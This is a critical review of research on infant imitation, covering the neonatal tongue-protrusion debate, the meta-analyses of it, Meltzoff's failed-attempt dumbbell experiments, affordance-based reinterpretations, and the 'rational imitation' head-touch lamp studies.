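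With only the traditional control, the researchers reproduced the traditional result. At 1 week and at 9 weeks, babies stuck out their tongues more at a protruding tongue than at an opening mouth. When the control was a happy face instead, the difference was no longer significant at any age. With nine gestures tested at four ages, there were 36 chances for babies to make a gesture significantly more often in response to that gesture than to each of the ten controls, and they never did. The 64 babies with enough data to follow over time stuck out their tongues more at a protruding tongue than at the objects, hands and sounds, but not significantly more than at an opening mouth, a happy face or a sad face. The babies also made happy faces more often at an adult saying "mmm" than at an adult with a happy face.

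Meltzoff, Murray and eleven other researchers (2018) disputed both the method and the conclusion in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*. They list eleven flaws that they think biased the experiment towards finding no imitation. Some concern the babies' condition. They sat through 11 minutes of changing gestures, balanced on the experimenter's lap without firm support, and some were drowsy. Other flaws concern the gestures. Newborns cannot make an "ee" sound, so they could not have copied one, and the hand gestures took place in front of the experimenter's face, which babies prefer to look at. Each demonstration also contained at most 30 seconds of action. An earlier review of 23 studies had found imitation in every study that showed a gesture for at least a minute, but in only 31% of those that showed it for 40 seconds or less.

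They then reanalysed the data, comparing how often babies stuck out their tongues when shown a tongue with their average across all ten controls. At every age, babies did it significantly more when shown a tongue. The effect size *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) ranged from 0.24 to 0.40. The 25 babies who completed every demonstration at every age stuck out their tongues about three times a minute when shown a tongue, and a little over one and a half times a minute during the controls.

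In 2019, Oostenbroek, Redshaw and colleagues answered in *Re-evaluating the neonatal imitation hypothesis* that the objections were post hoc, and proposed using a smaller set of controls, according to *Eliciting Imitation in Early Infancy*, by Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues. Meltzoff and colleagues replied that their objections restated advice already in print. They also reran the comparison against only the opening mouth, the happy face and the sad face, and the difference was still significant.

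The critics have the stronger statistical argument. Requiring babies to make a gesture more often after seeing it than after each of ten controls makes false negatives likely, since a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference will miss about two in ten. Averaging over the ten controls also has a weakness, because most of them were objects, hands and sounds, and babies may stick out their tongues at any lively, silent face. The narrower comparison removes most of that worry. These data probably do show a small effect specific to tongues.

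Copying a single gesture isn't enough to establish imitation. If babies copied only tongue protrusion, it would be simpler to suppose that seeing a tongue stick out triggers the same movement than that babies match bodies in general. Active intermodal mapping predicts that they match a range of acts. Meltzoff and colleagues can argue that the design hid imitation of the other gestures, and for "ee" they are surely right. For mouth opening, which features in the classic demonstrations, they have to argue that the short exposure, the scoring and the babies' state hid it.

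### Pooling the studies

Other researchers have varied the same features, so these objections can be checked against the whole literature. *Does neonatal imitation exist?* (Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, 2021) combined 336 effect sizes from 33 samples of babies up to six weeks old. The overall effect was *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96), which is conventionally between medium and large, but results varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

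The researchers tested 13 features of method that earlier reviews had suggested might explain the disagreement. These included how long the adult modelled the gesture, how long the baby had to respond, whether the baby sat in a padded seat, and whether she had already seen the adult's face. None made a significant difference overall, but the corresponding author's institution did. Of 16 research groups, six consistently found imitation.

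Davis and colleagues offer two explanations. Some laboratories may know how to create the conditions under which newborns imitate, though nobody has identified those conditions, perhaps because nobody writes them down. Or newborns may not imitate, and the positive results may come from researchers' freedom to choose how they run and analyse these studies. Laboratories have counted gestures, timed them, computed rates per minute and tallied matches against mismatches, and with that many options some analysis is likely to come out positive by chance.

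In one of their examples, from pilot work with 48 infants, babies answered a new adult with the previous adult's gesture. Meltzoff and Moore took this as a way of checking who someone is, but it is the opposite of what a test of imitation should find. Meltzoff and Moore gave no figures for it, so it could not lower the average in the meta-analysis, which did include the positive results of the follow-up experiment. The identity hypothesis may still be right, but it is hard to test with this procedure because both a match and a mismatch would count as evidence of imitation.

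Small studies also reported larger effects than big ones, and no small studies had correspondingly negative results. We would expect this pattern if researchers left disappointing small studies unpublished. Most of the individual effects cluster around zero, and a few very large ones raise the average. So 0.68 is probably too high, whichever explanation is true. Meltzoff's own reanalysis of the largest study gave roughly half that.

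The meta-analysis leaves some methodological objections open. More than half the studies did not report whether the babies had seen the experimenter beforehand, and only three explicitly prevented it, so the test of whether prior contact matters was weak. Coarse categories such as "tested at home" also combine quiet homes with noisy ones. The meta-analysts aren't neutral, since all seven co-wrote the 2016 study, and neither are several of their critics, who had built careers on positive findings. Davis and colleagues recommend preregistered replications across many laboratories, led by people with no stake in the answer. They add that even if someone finds the right conditions, an ability this hard to elicit would be an odd foundation for social understanding, because if babies use it daily to learn about people, it should show up in an ordinary living room.

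Nagy and colleagues think that researchers have tested babies too late, and point out that most failures to find imitation came from babies more than a week old. They tested 42 newborns aged up to three days on sticking out the tongue, tilting the head to look upwards, and extending two or three fingers. They reported that the babies copied gestures of all three kinds, a range that tests of tongue movements alone cannot show. However, the experimenter had no fixed rule for when to stop. On average she spent 192 seconds on the head tilt and 359 on the three fingers. An experimenter who stops just after a baby happens to match will record too many matches. Davis and colleagues left the experiment out of their meta-analysis because it lacked exact statistics for non-significant results.

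### What else could bring out a tongue

Susan Jones, who ran the experiment with the elbows, found that 4-week-olds also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and in response to music. She suggests that they are exploring or simply aroused. A baby who finds a moving tongue more interesting than an opening mouth will stick out her own tongue more at the tongue, and so appear to copy it. Michon, Zamorano-Abramson and Aboitiz (2022), in *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains*, take these findings to show that tongue protrusion is not specifically imitative. Nagy and colleagues object that Jones did not show the babies an adult's tongue for comparison. They also cite their own study of 115 newborns, who stuck out their tongues more when they saw someone else do it, but did not move their arms or fingers more. This is evidence against general excitement, but less so against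 the idea that young babies express interest with their mouths in particular. *Mouth Movements as Possible Cues of Social Interest at Birth* gives that idea some support, since the newborns in that experiment moved their mouths more at someone talking to them than at someone silent.

Keven and Akins (2017) propose that these movements are part of the development of breathing and swallowing. Ultrasound shows fetuses making many of the same mouth and tongue movements by about 28 weeks of gestation, with nobody to copy. The movements fade around three months after birth, as the baby's body prepares for solid food, and reports of newborn imitation fade at roughly the same age. The proposal explains why tongue movements are so common in these experiments and why an onlooker so easily sees a match. It does not by itself explain why babies would stick their tongues out more at a tongue than at an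 opening mouth. Explaining that also requires Jones's arousal explanation, a specific trigger, or selective reporting. Of the 21 commentaries the journal published on their article, ten held that newborn imitation probably doesn't exist, six defended it, and five were noncommittal.

The evidence that newborns imitate is patchy for every gesture, including tongue protrusion, which has the strongest support. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* reports a tally from an older review in which 63% of the conditions tested showed no imitation, as did 48% of the experiments on tongue protrusion.

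### Learning to match

Children eventually copy facial movements. If they aren't born able to, they have to learn which of their own movements looks like the one they see. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has proposed that they do this through ordinary associative learning, in which two things that keep occurring together become connected in the mind.

When a baby closes her hand while looking at it, the command to close it and the sight of it closing occur together. After many repetitions, the sight alone starts to activate the command. Someone else's closing hand looks much the same, so seeing it activates the command too. The baby can't watch her own face, but she can see other people copy her expressions. When she smiles and her father smiles back, she feels her own smile while seeing his. A mirror would also let her see a smile as she feels one. Michon and colleagues report that mothers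 copy their babies' faces and sounds more than the babies copy theirs, so babies have plenty of opportunity to learn this way.

Meltzoff uses the experiments on being copied to show that 14-month-olds recognize when someone is matching their actions. On Heyes's account, being copied is also how infants become able to match actions in the first place. This would explain why the toddlers failed to copy an action involving the elbow, since few parents imitate such actions. But unless someone supplies the pairings and watches what happens, any success can be explained by earlier pairings and any failure by the lack of them.

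In *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026) had one group of 4-month-olds play with a toy mirror every day for two weeks, so that the infants could see their faces move as they felt them move. A control group did not get this experience. Afterwards, both groups watched other people's facial actions. The mirror group showed more activity in the sensorimotor cortex, the part of the brain that handles movement and bodily sensation, but did not copy the faces any more than the control group did.

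The result supports only part of Heyes's theory. Experience of one's own face changes how the brain processes other people's faces, but nobody has yet shown that this change produces imitation. Bial's *Could seeing themselves in a mirror help babies copy others?* (2026) suggests that longer practice might produce it. The brain result is also compatible with an inborn link that practice strengthens. Newborns remain the decisive case because an infant 42 minutes old has had no time for the pairings. One good demonstration that such infants match several gestures would refute the claim that all matching is learned.

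### Does early copying predict later understanding?

If matching at birth starts a child towards understanding people, we might expect babies who match more to do better socially later on. The 2016 team followed 71 of the infants in its study to 18 months. They measured how well the children copied actions on objects, shared attention with an adult, imitated in time with a partner and recognized themselves in a mirror. Early tongue protrusion predicted none of these, even when the researchers scored it in the generous way that Meltzoff and colleagues prefer. The average correlation was 0.027, with a confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.075.

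Simpson, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Neonatal imitation and early social experience predict gaze following abilities*, got the opposite result with 119 infant macaques. Monkeys that matched facial gestures in their first week were better at following another's gaze at seven months. But they may not have been imitating. A later reanalysis pooled all 163 macaques in the published studies and found that they did not match gestures more often than chance. They smacked their lips as readily when they saw a mouth opening as when they saw lips smacking. So the first-week gesture scores may have measured something else, such as how alert a monkey was or how much it responded to faces, either of which could plausibly help it follow gaze.

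The human result is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. How often a baby stuck out her tongue after seeing someone else do it at one age barely predicted how often she did so at another, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.28. A measure this unstable over three weeks is unlikely to predict anything at 18 months, so the null result could mean either that the ability doesn't matter or that the researchers measured it badly. Meltzoff's theory also doesn't strictly require individual differences to persist. If every healthy newborn has the link, those who show it more on a given day may have no lasting advantage. A father's home video in *Neonatal Imitation, Intersubjectivity, and Children With Atypical Development* shows his 3-day-old son, who was later diagnosed with autism, apparently copying someone sticking out their tongue. It is one anecdote, but it also suggests that any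 connection between early matching and later social skill is indirect.

The human data do not show a strong correlation, so the theory loses a source of support. Even a strong correlation would have been only weak evidence that imitation causes understanding.

### If newborns do not imitate

Current evidence doesn't show that newborns match other people's acts in general, but it doesn't rule out that they do so under narrow conditions. If they don't match acts at all, the first step of the "like me" hypothesis, that infants are born with a link between seeing an act and doing it, is false. But the other two steps only require the infant to have that link by the time she starts projecting her own experience onto others.

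The timing fits the theory reasonably well. Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may begin at about six to eight months, well before the blindfold experiments at 12 months and the experiments on being copied at 14 months. The three-month-olds with the sticky mittens were younger, but they could see their own hands, so they didn't need to match a face they could see to their own, which they could only feel.

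Other parts of the theory change more if infants have to learn which of their own movements match the ones they see. Meltzoff and Moore's imaginary paralysed infant could no longer recognize people as like herself, because she could not move and see the same movement at once. Children whom adults rarely copy might also be slower to connect other people's faces with their own, which researchers could test.

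The argument with Tomasello over whether imitation or the understanding of intentions comes first also becomes harder to settle. Copying on the day of birth would plainly precede any understanding of intentions, but copying at seven months would not, since the mitten experiments suggest that three-month-olds can register what a hand is reaching for after a little practice.

The reply to Strawson also needs repair, because it relied on a code that covered the infant's own acts and other people's from the start. On Heyes's account, the infant at first feels her own acts and sees other people's with no connection between the two. Meltzoff could say that the connection is in place before she has any idea of trying, so that the idea applies to both as soon as she has it. That seems possible, but an associative link might only make her move when she sees someone move, without her noticing that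 they are doing the same thing. The 14-month-olds who tested their imitators had evidently noticed the likeness. Unlike an inborn common code, a learned match does not explain how a child gets from linked movements to noticing that they are alike.

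## Do toddlers copy what people do or what they mean to do?

Children clearly imitate at 18 months, and Meltzoff's 1995 dumbbell experiment relied on this. In a *failed-attempt test* like his, a child watches an adult try and fail to do something, and the experimenter records whether the child then completes the act the adult seemed to intend.

### Five toys and four groups

The dumbbell was one of five toys. The others were a box with a recessed button that set off a buzzer when pushed with a wooden stick, a rubber loop that could hang on a prong, a string of beads that fitted into a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over an upright peg. Each toy had a *target act*, such as pushing the button with the stick, that toddlers seldom produced by themselves. The adult deliberately missed three times in about 20 seconds, each time differently. With the box, the stick came down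 to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. In a later version by Huang and colleagues, which used replicas of the toys, the adult gave no sign in words or expression that anything had gone wrong.

Meltzoff tested 40 children in four groups of ten. Those who saw the adult succeed produced an average of 3.80 of the five target acts, and those who saw him fail produced 4.00. Children who saw no demonstration produced 1.20, and those who saw the adult handle the toys without trying for the target act, for example by pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards, produced 1.00. Watching three failures therefore helped children about as much as watching three successes, while watching the adult merely handle the toys did not help.

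Nine of the ten children in the neutral-handling group copied the adult's arbitrary acts, so toddlers will evidently copy a movement that achieves nothing. The children who saw the adult fail could therefore have copied the failed attempts, but most of the time they did what the adult had been trying to do.

Infants of 12 months or younger generally don't do this. Meltzoff reports a 1999 study in which 15-month-olds behaved much like the 18-month-olds, but 9-month-olds who saw failed attempts did no better than those who saw no demonstration. The 9-month-olds did produce the target acts after seeing an adult succeed, so clumsiness can't explain their result. Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello (1999) found that 12-month-olds also seldom completed acts they had seen fail, while 18-month-olds completed 72% of those acts and 84% of the acts they had seen succeed.

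Children therefore copy completed acts before they can complete failed ones, which fits the idea that imitation helps to produce an understanding of goals. But other things that come before 15 months, including a great deal of experience with toys, could also help to produce it. And if the three-month-olds with the sticky mittens did register which toy a hand was reaching for, children have some grasp of goals well before they can complete a failed act.

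### A person and a machine

In his second experiment, Meltzoff tested whether toddlers would complete any failed movement or only a person's. He built a plastic and wood device with short poles for arms and pincers for hands. It gripped the dumbbell and pulled outwards until one pincer slipped off, tracing the same path as the adult's hands. After watching a person fail, 60% of the children pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% after watching the machine fail.

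Heyes suggested that the machine might have inhibited the children. Meltzoff answers that they all approached the toy and picked it up after the machine had handled it, with no sign of wariness. Children also pulled the dumbbell apart when they had seen the machine do so, which shows that they could learn from its successes, though not from its failures. Meltzoff argues that a success visibly changes the toy, whereas a failure leaves it as it was, so the child has to interpret the movement itself.

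This is good evidence that toddlers treat the two demonstrations differently, but the person and the machine differed in many ways, and Meltzoff says he has not isolated which differences matter. Children might respond to a face, to the way limbs bend, or to signs that something is communicating with them. Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn (2001) ran the test with a nonhuman agent that had a face and responded to the child. Huang and Charman (2005), in *Gradations of emulation learning in infants’ imitation of actions on objects*, count that experiment among the successful replications of Meltzoff's result, so the demonstrator probably doesn't have to be human.

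Work with robots also suggests that a robot's behaviour matters as well as its appearance. According to the review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants*, 17-month-olds in one study followed a person's gaze more often than a robot's. But toddlers may understand what a robot is referring to if it speaks while they are learning about an object, or if it has already interacted with adults. Of the ten studies in the review that used humanoid robots to examine how children understand actions, only one concerned failed attempts.

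The "like me" hypothesis can account for toddlers attributing goals to a nonhuman agent, since having a face and taking turns both make it resemble the child. But almost anything resembles a child in some respect. Meltzoff's machine had two arms and pulled at a toy, and that was evidently not enough for toddlers to attribute a goal to it. The hypothesis can predict which things toddlers will attribute goals to only if researchers specify in advance which similarities count. Otherwise, the results fit equally well with the idea that infants look for signs of an agent without ever comparing it with themselves.

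### What the toys give away

A toddler who watches someone lower a string of beads until it brushes the rim of a cylinder may learn that the beads could go inside, without thinking about what the person wants. Psychologists call the possible uses of an object its *affordances*, and Huang and colleagues argue that the failed attempts in Meltzoff's study showed them to the children. When the adult merely handled the beads, they dropped onto the table without touching the cylinder, but during the failed attempts they crossed its rim each time. Similarly, the square stood on edge during neutral handling but came down nearly flat over the peg during the failed attempts. The neutral-handling group therefore missed information about the toys as well as the adult's goal.

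To separate the two, they invented two kinds of demonstration that showed what the toys could do but contained no visible attempt. In one, the child looked at the toy for ten seconds, the adult did the target act behind a cardboard screen, and the child then saw the result (or, for the buzzer, only heard it). In the other, the adult held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart, such as the beads just above the cylinder, for ten seconds and then put them back. Each of their two experiments tested 40 children, ten per group. The children were about 19 months old in the first and 17 months in the second.

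Huang and colleagues also scored the responses in two ways. The first was Meltzoff's method, which counted a target act if it occurred at any time in the 20 seconds after the child received the toy. Because toddlers do several things with a toy in 20 seconds, the researchers also recorded what each child did first. The table gives the percentage of trials on which children produced the target act.

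| What the child saw | Experiment 1, first action | Experiment 1, any time in 20 s | Experiment 2, first action | Experiment 2, any time in 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful act | 60 | 76 | 62 | 70 |
| Failed attempt | 32 | 54 | 24 | 44 |
| Start and result only | 26 | 48 | 16 | 39 |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 28 | 48 |
| Neutral handling | 12 | 25 | – | – |

Over the full 20 seconds, children who had seen no attempt did about as well as those who had seen a failed one. In the first experiment, the failed-attempt group also did not differ significantly from the group that saw successes, and it did better than the neutral-handling group, as Meltzoff had found. When only first actions were counted, children who had seen a success produced significantly more target acts than any other group, and the failed-attempt group was no longer significantly better than the neutral-handling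 group.

Huang and colleagues think a child's first action is a better guide to what she learned by watching than her later actions, which also reflect what she found out by playing. In their interpretation, toddlers who saw a failed attempt first explored the toy and then discovered what they could do with it.

A child's first action is a better test of whether she has copied a movement than of whether she has grasped a goal. A child who has seen only failed attempts knows at best what the adult was trying to do, and still has to find a movement that achieves it, so we would expect her to need a try or two. The timings in the first experiment fit this. When children who had seen failures produced the target act, they took 5.9 seconds on average, close to the 5.4 seconds of those who had seen successes. The neutral-handling group took 10.9 seconds. In the second experiment, however, the groups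 did not differ reliably in speed.

The comparisons are also weaker evidence than they seem, because with ten children in a group, a sizeable difference can easily fail to reach significance. In the first experiment, the children who saw only the start and the result did not differ significantly from either the failed-attempt group or the neutral-handling group. If that meant the demonstrations were equally informative, seeing the start and the result would be as useful as seeing a failed attempt, but also no more useful than seeing neutral handling. Bellagamba and Tomasello had found that 18-month-olds completed more acts after seeing failed attempts than after seeing only the result. Huang and colleagues suggest that the children in their own study did better because they also saw the toy's starting state.

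The failed-attempt groups did worse here, at 54% and 44% compared with Meltzoff's 80%. Stricter scoring may explain part of the gap, because Huang and colleagues counted near misses separately. Children in their neutral-handling group also hardly ever copied the arbitrary acts, doing so on 10% of trials even when the researchers counted second actions. Ten children had five toys each, so 10% is five of 50 trials, and at most five children copied an act, compared with Meltzoff's nine.

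That discrepancy matters because the arbitrary acts were deliberate. The adult had to concentrate to slide a stick along the top of a box. Huang and colleagues ask why toddlers didn't copy this if they copy what people mean to do. They answer that toddlers reproduce acts that fit an object's affordances, such as pushing a button. Toddlers could also recognize that an act is deliberate but find it too dull to repeat, so the low rate does not show that they missed the adult's intention. It does show how much the test depends on whether a child likes the target act.

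Children can learn about objects from failures. Meltzoff cites Want and Harris's finding that 3-year-olds learn more from an adult who fails and then succeeds than from one who only succeeds. He takes this to show that goals matter in imitation, but a mistake and its correction also show more clearly than a success alone what makes a tool work.

### Taking the person out of the picture

In a 2005 study, Huang and Charman went further by filming the target acts and digitally erasing either the person or the moving part of the toy from some of the videos. In one video, a stick rose from the table by itself, moved to the box and pressed the button. In another, a pair of empty hands made the same movements. A third video was unedited, and a fourth showed only the toy at rest. The 40 children, who were about 17 months old, then received the real toys.

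Children who saw the toys move by themselves produced the target act within 20 seconds on 64% of trials, and those who saw the unedited video did so on 60%. Children who saw the empty hands did so on 30%, which was not significantly more than the 16% for those who saw the toys at rest. The children's first actions showed the same pattern. At this age, children seem to learn much more about what to do from the movement of the objects than from the movement of the person's hands.

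A further experiment, with 20 children, used the same method to show failed attempts. The stick rose and came down beside the button, twice. Children who watched these unassisted failures produced the target act on 56% of trials, compared with 60% for those who watched unassisted successes. The failures never showed the result, so the children who watched them could not have been copying it. Huang and Charman conclude that children can pass the failed-attempt test without attributing an intention to anyone.

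Children probably did not need to see a person moving most of the toys, though the person was not completely absent. Each video began with a still frame of the demonstrator's hands resting on either side of the toy, so a child could have supposed that he caused what happened next. A stick that lifts itself off a table and repeatedly just misses a button also looks rather as if it is trying to reach the button. The children may have mistakenly attributed a goal to the stick, which would still be a form of goal-reading. Meltzoff's machine had visible pincers that accounted for the movement, which may be why it did not have this effect.

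### The dumbbell that stays whole

Meltzoff accepts that some of his toys may have contained clues to what could be done with them, so he relies on the dumbbell for his argument. The dumbbell doesn't change while the adult pulls on it and his grip slips, so the child can't get such a clue from it. When he analysed the dumbbell separately, the effect was still statistically significant. The adult held the same two ends in the neutral-handling group, so the position of his hands can't explain the effect.

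Huang and Charman's results for the dumbbell support Meltzoff more than their conclusion suggests. In the video of unassisted failures, the dumbbell floated up and moved about in one piece, and none of the ten children who watched it pulled the dumbbell apart as their first action. Five of the ten children who had seen it come apart by itself did so. With the other four toys, children who saw failures produced the target act first on 40% of trials, compared with about 33% for those who saw successes. Huang and Charman note that the dumbbell was an exception and suggest that it gave no visible evidence of having separable parts. Meltzoff thinks it is the critical test for exactly that reason.

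These numbers are small and sometimes odd. Only two of the ten children who watched the unedited video of a person pulling the dumbbell apart did the same as their first action, so the toy may have been hard to follow on a screen. By the end of the 20 seconds, four of the ten who had watched it float in one piece had separated it, compared with two of the ten who had seen it at rest. Still, the affordance explanation works well for the beads, loop, stick and square, but badly for the dumbbell. Much of the original evidence that toddlers infer goals from failed attempts therefore depends on the dumbbell.

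A toddler might also succeed with the dumbbell by copying the adult's movement. The adult pulls outwards on both ends, and if the toddler does the same and her hands don't slip, the dumbbell comes apart, whether or not she expected it to. Meltzoff replies to explanations of this kind that the machine's pincers followed the same outward path and had no effect on what children did. But on his own theory, children match other people's bodies to their own, and they might not be able to do that with a pair of pincers. Mimicry of people, together with an interest in reproducing visible results, would then explain everything the children did with the dumbbell, including their success after seeing the machine succeed.

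An experiment by Meltzoff is evidence against mimicry. An adult gripped the ends of a dumbbell and tried to yank it apart, but his hands slid off. Meltzoff then gave the dumbbell to 18-month-olds, whose hands were too small to grip it easily as the adult had. Some held one end between their knees and pulled the other upwards with both hands. Others put their hands against the inside faces of the cubes at the ends and pushed outwards. These movements look nothing like the adult's, but they would pull the dumbbell apart, as he was trying to do.

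A child might still have decided for herself that the large dumbbell should come apart, perhaps because she had played with a similar toy. To test this, we can compare her group with children who only saw an adult handle the large dumbbell. If those children try just as inventively to pull it apart, the goal came from the toy. If they don't, the most natural explanation is that the first group took the goal from the adult and looked for their own way to reach it. Goal emulation predicts this behavior, but neither mimicry nor the affordance explanation predicts it for a toy that never moved apart.

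### On purpose and by accident

Huang and colleagues also object that a child watching the failed-attempt test may have no way of knowing that the adult failed. An adult who drops beads beside a cylinder may have wanted them there. One way to avoid this problem is for the adult to signal which of her acts were mistakes.

Malinda Carpenter, Nameera Akhtar and Michael Tomasello tested this question in 1998 with children aged 14 to 18 months. An adult performed two acts on an object, saying "There!" after one, as if it were deliberate, and "Whoops!" after the other, as if it were an accident. Huang and Charman report that the children tended to copy the deliberate act. This is hard to explain by affordances alone (what the children learned the object could do), because they saw both acts. Children who copied whatever people do would have copied the accident too.

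The words, however, help the child a good deal. By this age she has probably heard "whoops" when something spilled and "there" when something worked. She could have learned that actions accompanied by "whoops" are not worth repeating, without understanding that the speaker meant to do something else. To rule out this explanation, researchers could mark the accident with a signal the child had never encountered, or show it only through the person's movements.

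The order of events can also be a problem. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a later set of tests for children under four, includes a version of the task. The experimenter flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a purple button and says "There!", and the lid opens to show a fish. She then asks, "Can you make it work?" The child passes by pressing the button and leaving the lid alone. A child who ignored the words and repeated whatever came just before the fish would also pass. Swapping the order of the two actions for half the children would fix this.

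Another study by Carpenter and colleagues, from 2002, gave 2-year-olds information about the goal before they saw how to reach it. The task was to pull a pin out of a box and open its door. Some children first saw the box already open, some saw the adult open other boxes, and some saw her try and fail. All of them then watched her do it correctly. According to Huang and Charman, each of these groups opened the box and copied the adult's method more often than children who had seen only the correct demonstration or had first seen something irrelevant.

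Every child saw the box open in the end, so the affordance explanation is weaker here. But the groups had learned different amounts about boxes and doors beforehand, and a child who already knows the result may find the steps easier to follow and remember. Still, the improvement in copying fits Tomasello's view that understanding intentions comes before imitation.

### What completing the act is evidence of

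If the toddler with the big dumbbell did take the goal from the adult, she might think of it as what he intended, as what he wanted, or just as what the pulling was for. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism*, which found that autistic children completed failed acts as well as other children did, discusses the objection that the test may measure an understanding of desires instead of intentions. It replies, drawing on Searle, that a desire is satisfied however the desired thing comes about, whereas an intention is satisfied only when someone carries it out. Because the child in the test has to finish an action, it argues, she must be responding to an intention.

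The distinction is sound, but it seems to support the opposite conclusion. If the adult intended to pull the dumbbell apart, the child doesn't carry out his intention by pulling it apart herself, because he still hasn't done it. But she does bring about what he wanted. Her behaviour therefore fits an understanding of his desire at least as well as an understanding of his intention. As Meltzoff allowed, it also fits the simpler idea that separation was the goal of the pulling.

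Completing the adult's attempted act also doesn't show how the child came to understand the goal. Meltzoff chose the test because toddlers like to re-enact what they see and cannot yet answer questions about it. The child responds by imitating, but the test would work equally well if she had learned to read goals by watching people, by acting for herself, or without any help from imitation. The test can also miss a child's understanding, since a toddler who knew what the adult was trying to do but preferred to bang the dumbbell on the table would count as having failed.

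Researchers could test whether imitation produces the ability to understand intentions by giving some children extra practice at imitating. Twelve-month-olds would be suitable because they copy completed acts but seldom complete failed ones. One group could play copying games with an adult for some weeks, while another spent the same time with the same adult and toys but without copying. If the copying group began to complete failed acts sooner, on toys that neither group had seen, that would be evidence that imitation produces the ability. A third group could practise pulling at stiff toys by themselves. If only that group improved, it would suggest that the effort mattered rather than the copying.

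## Can imitation and understanding occur without each other?

Another way to study how imitation and the understanding of intentions are related is to look for one without the other. Understanding without any copying, even inward copying, would refute the claim that understanding consists in copying, and copying without understanding would refute the reverse claim. Such cases would still leave open whether one helps the other develop. For example, many people learn to read by sounding words out and later read silently without doing so, but sounding words out may be how they became able to read silently.

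Some experiments suggest that imitation and understanding are already hard to separate at age one. Infants copied an odd act when the adult seemed to have had a reason for choosing it, and tended to leave it out otherwise. Other researchers think these infants weren't considering reasons at all.

### Turning on a lamp with the forehead

In *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay* (Meltzoff, 1988), twelve 14-month-olds watched an adult touch a panel with his forehead, which made it light up. A week later, 8 of them (67%) copied this odd act, compared with none of 24 controls. Half of the controls had seen the adult light the panel with a foot switch while holding the sides of its box, so an interest in the light doesn't explain the result.

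Infants used their heads even though a hand would have been easier. In Meltzoff's experiment, one possible reason is that the panel would not have responded to a hand, because he had switched it off for the second visit so that it couldn't prompt the infants. But in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001) used a lamp that worked, and many infants still used their heads. The researchers suggested that infants notice that the adult's hands are free and conclude that she must have some reason for not using them.

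They tested this by giving the adult an excuse. She said that she was cold and asked for a blanket. In one group she hung it round her shoulders and left her hands free, and in the other she held it closed with both hands. She then lit the lamp with her forehead three times. A week later, 9 of the 13 infants who had seen her hands free used their heads, compared with 3 of the 14 who had seen her holding the blanket. (The 2001 paper prints 75% and 27%, but its counts of infants fit the 69% and 21% that the team published in 2002.)

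The infants who didn't copy the adult had not simply forgotten what she had done. Of the 11 in the blanket group who didn't use their heads, six pointed at her, often smiling or giggling. All 27 infants touched the lamp with a hand at least once, and nine of the 12 who used their heads did so after they had already lit it by hand. Gergely and colleagues thought these nine might be trying to discover what was so good about using one's head, or reminding the adult of her funny trick.

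Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, found a similar pattern in 32 younger infants with a task that had no blanket. An adult made a toy dog walk up to the door of a house, pause, and jump down the chimney. The door was locked for half the infants and open for the other half, but it was always open when the infants took their turn. Thirteen of the 16 infants who had seen the demonstration with the door open (81%) put the dog down the chimney at least once, compared with seven of the 16 who had seen it with the door locked (44%).

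The difference appeared mainly in the second of the two trials and was not significant in the first. The procedure also allows a simpler explanation. After the demonstration, the adult opened the door and said that it was open. This was new information only to infants who had seen it locked, and they may have put the dog through the door simply because its opening had drawn their attention to it.

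Schwier and colleagues argue that the infants understood the adult's intention as well as her goal, because infants who ask why she chose a particular plan understand something about her choice. If they are right, 12-month-old infants already use an understanding of intentions to decide what to copy, as Tomasello's view would predict. But the results could also be explained without assuming that infants think the adult has anything in mind. An infant could work out from the goal, the act and the obstacles alone that using the head is the most efficient means available to someone whose hands are full.

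### What the blanket might have done

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suggested that infants looked at the blanket instead of the adult's head because an adult wrapped up to the neck is a strange sight. They repeated the two original conditions and added a third, in which the adult put the blanket on at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played ball with the infant by kicking. By the time she lit the lamp, the infant was used to how she looked.

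In this condition, 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch, about as many as when the adult's hands were free. If infants considered reasons, few should have copied it, since the adult had been unable to use her hands for several minutes. This result is the best evidence against the idea that infants weigh reasons, though the sample was small. The opposite manipulation was less convincing. When the adult's hands were free but she had put two red smiley faces on the table, 8 of 15 infants copied her, which did not differ significantly from either original condition.

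Markus Paulus and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2011. Infants put their hands on the table for support when they lean forward, so the act they see doesn't resemble one they can perform unless the adult's hands are on the table too. Infants did copy the head touch more when the adult rested her hands on the table, even with a ball in each, and less when she held her hands in the air or hid them under a blanket fastened with a button.

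In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply that infants may have thought the hidden hands were busy, and may not know what a button on a blanket does. The explanation also doesn't easily account for why infants who had got used to the blanket copied the adult even though they couldn't see her hands on the table.

Later studies disagree about whether there is a difference to explain. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) tested 63 children, 30 in a laboratory and 33 at home or in day care. They expected more copying when the adult's hands were visible but did not find this. However, the adult in their study put the blanket on without pretending to be cold, so the children had less indication of why her hands were unavailable.

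In *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*, Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017) recorded where 34 infants looked during the demonstration. The infants watched the head action about as much in both conditions, which counts against distraction. But they also did not show the usual difference in copying, so we cannot determine from this experiment what produces that difference when it does occur.

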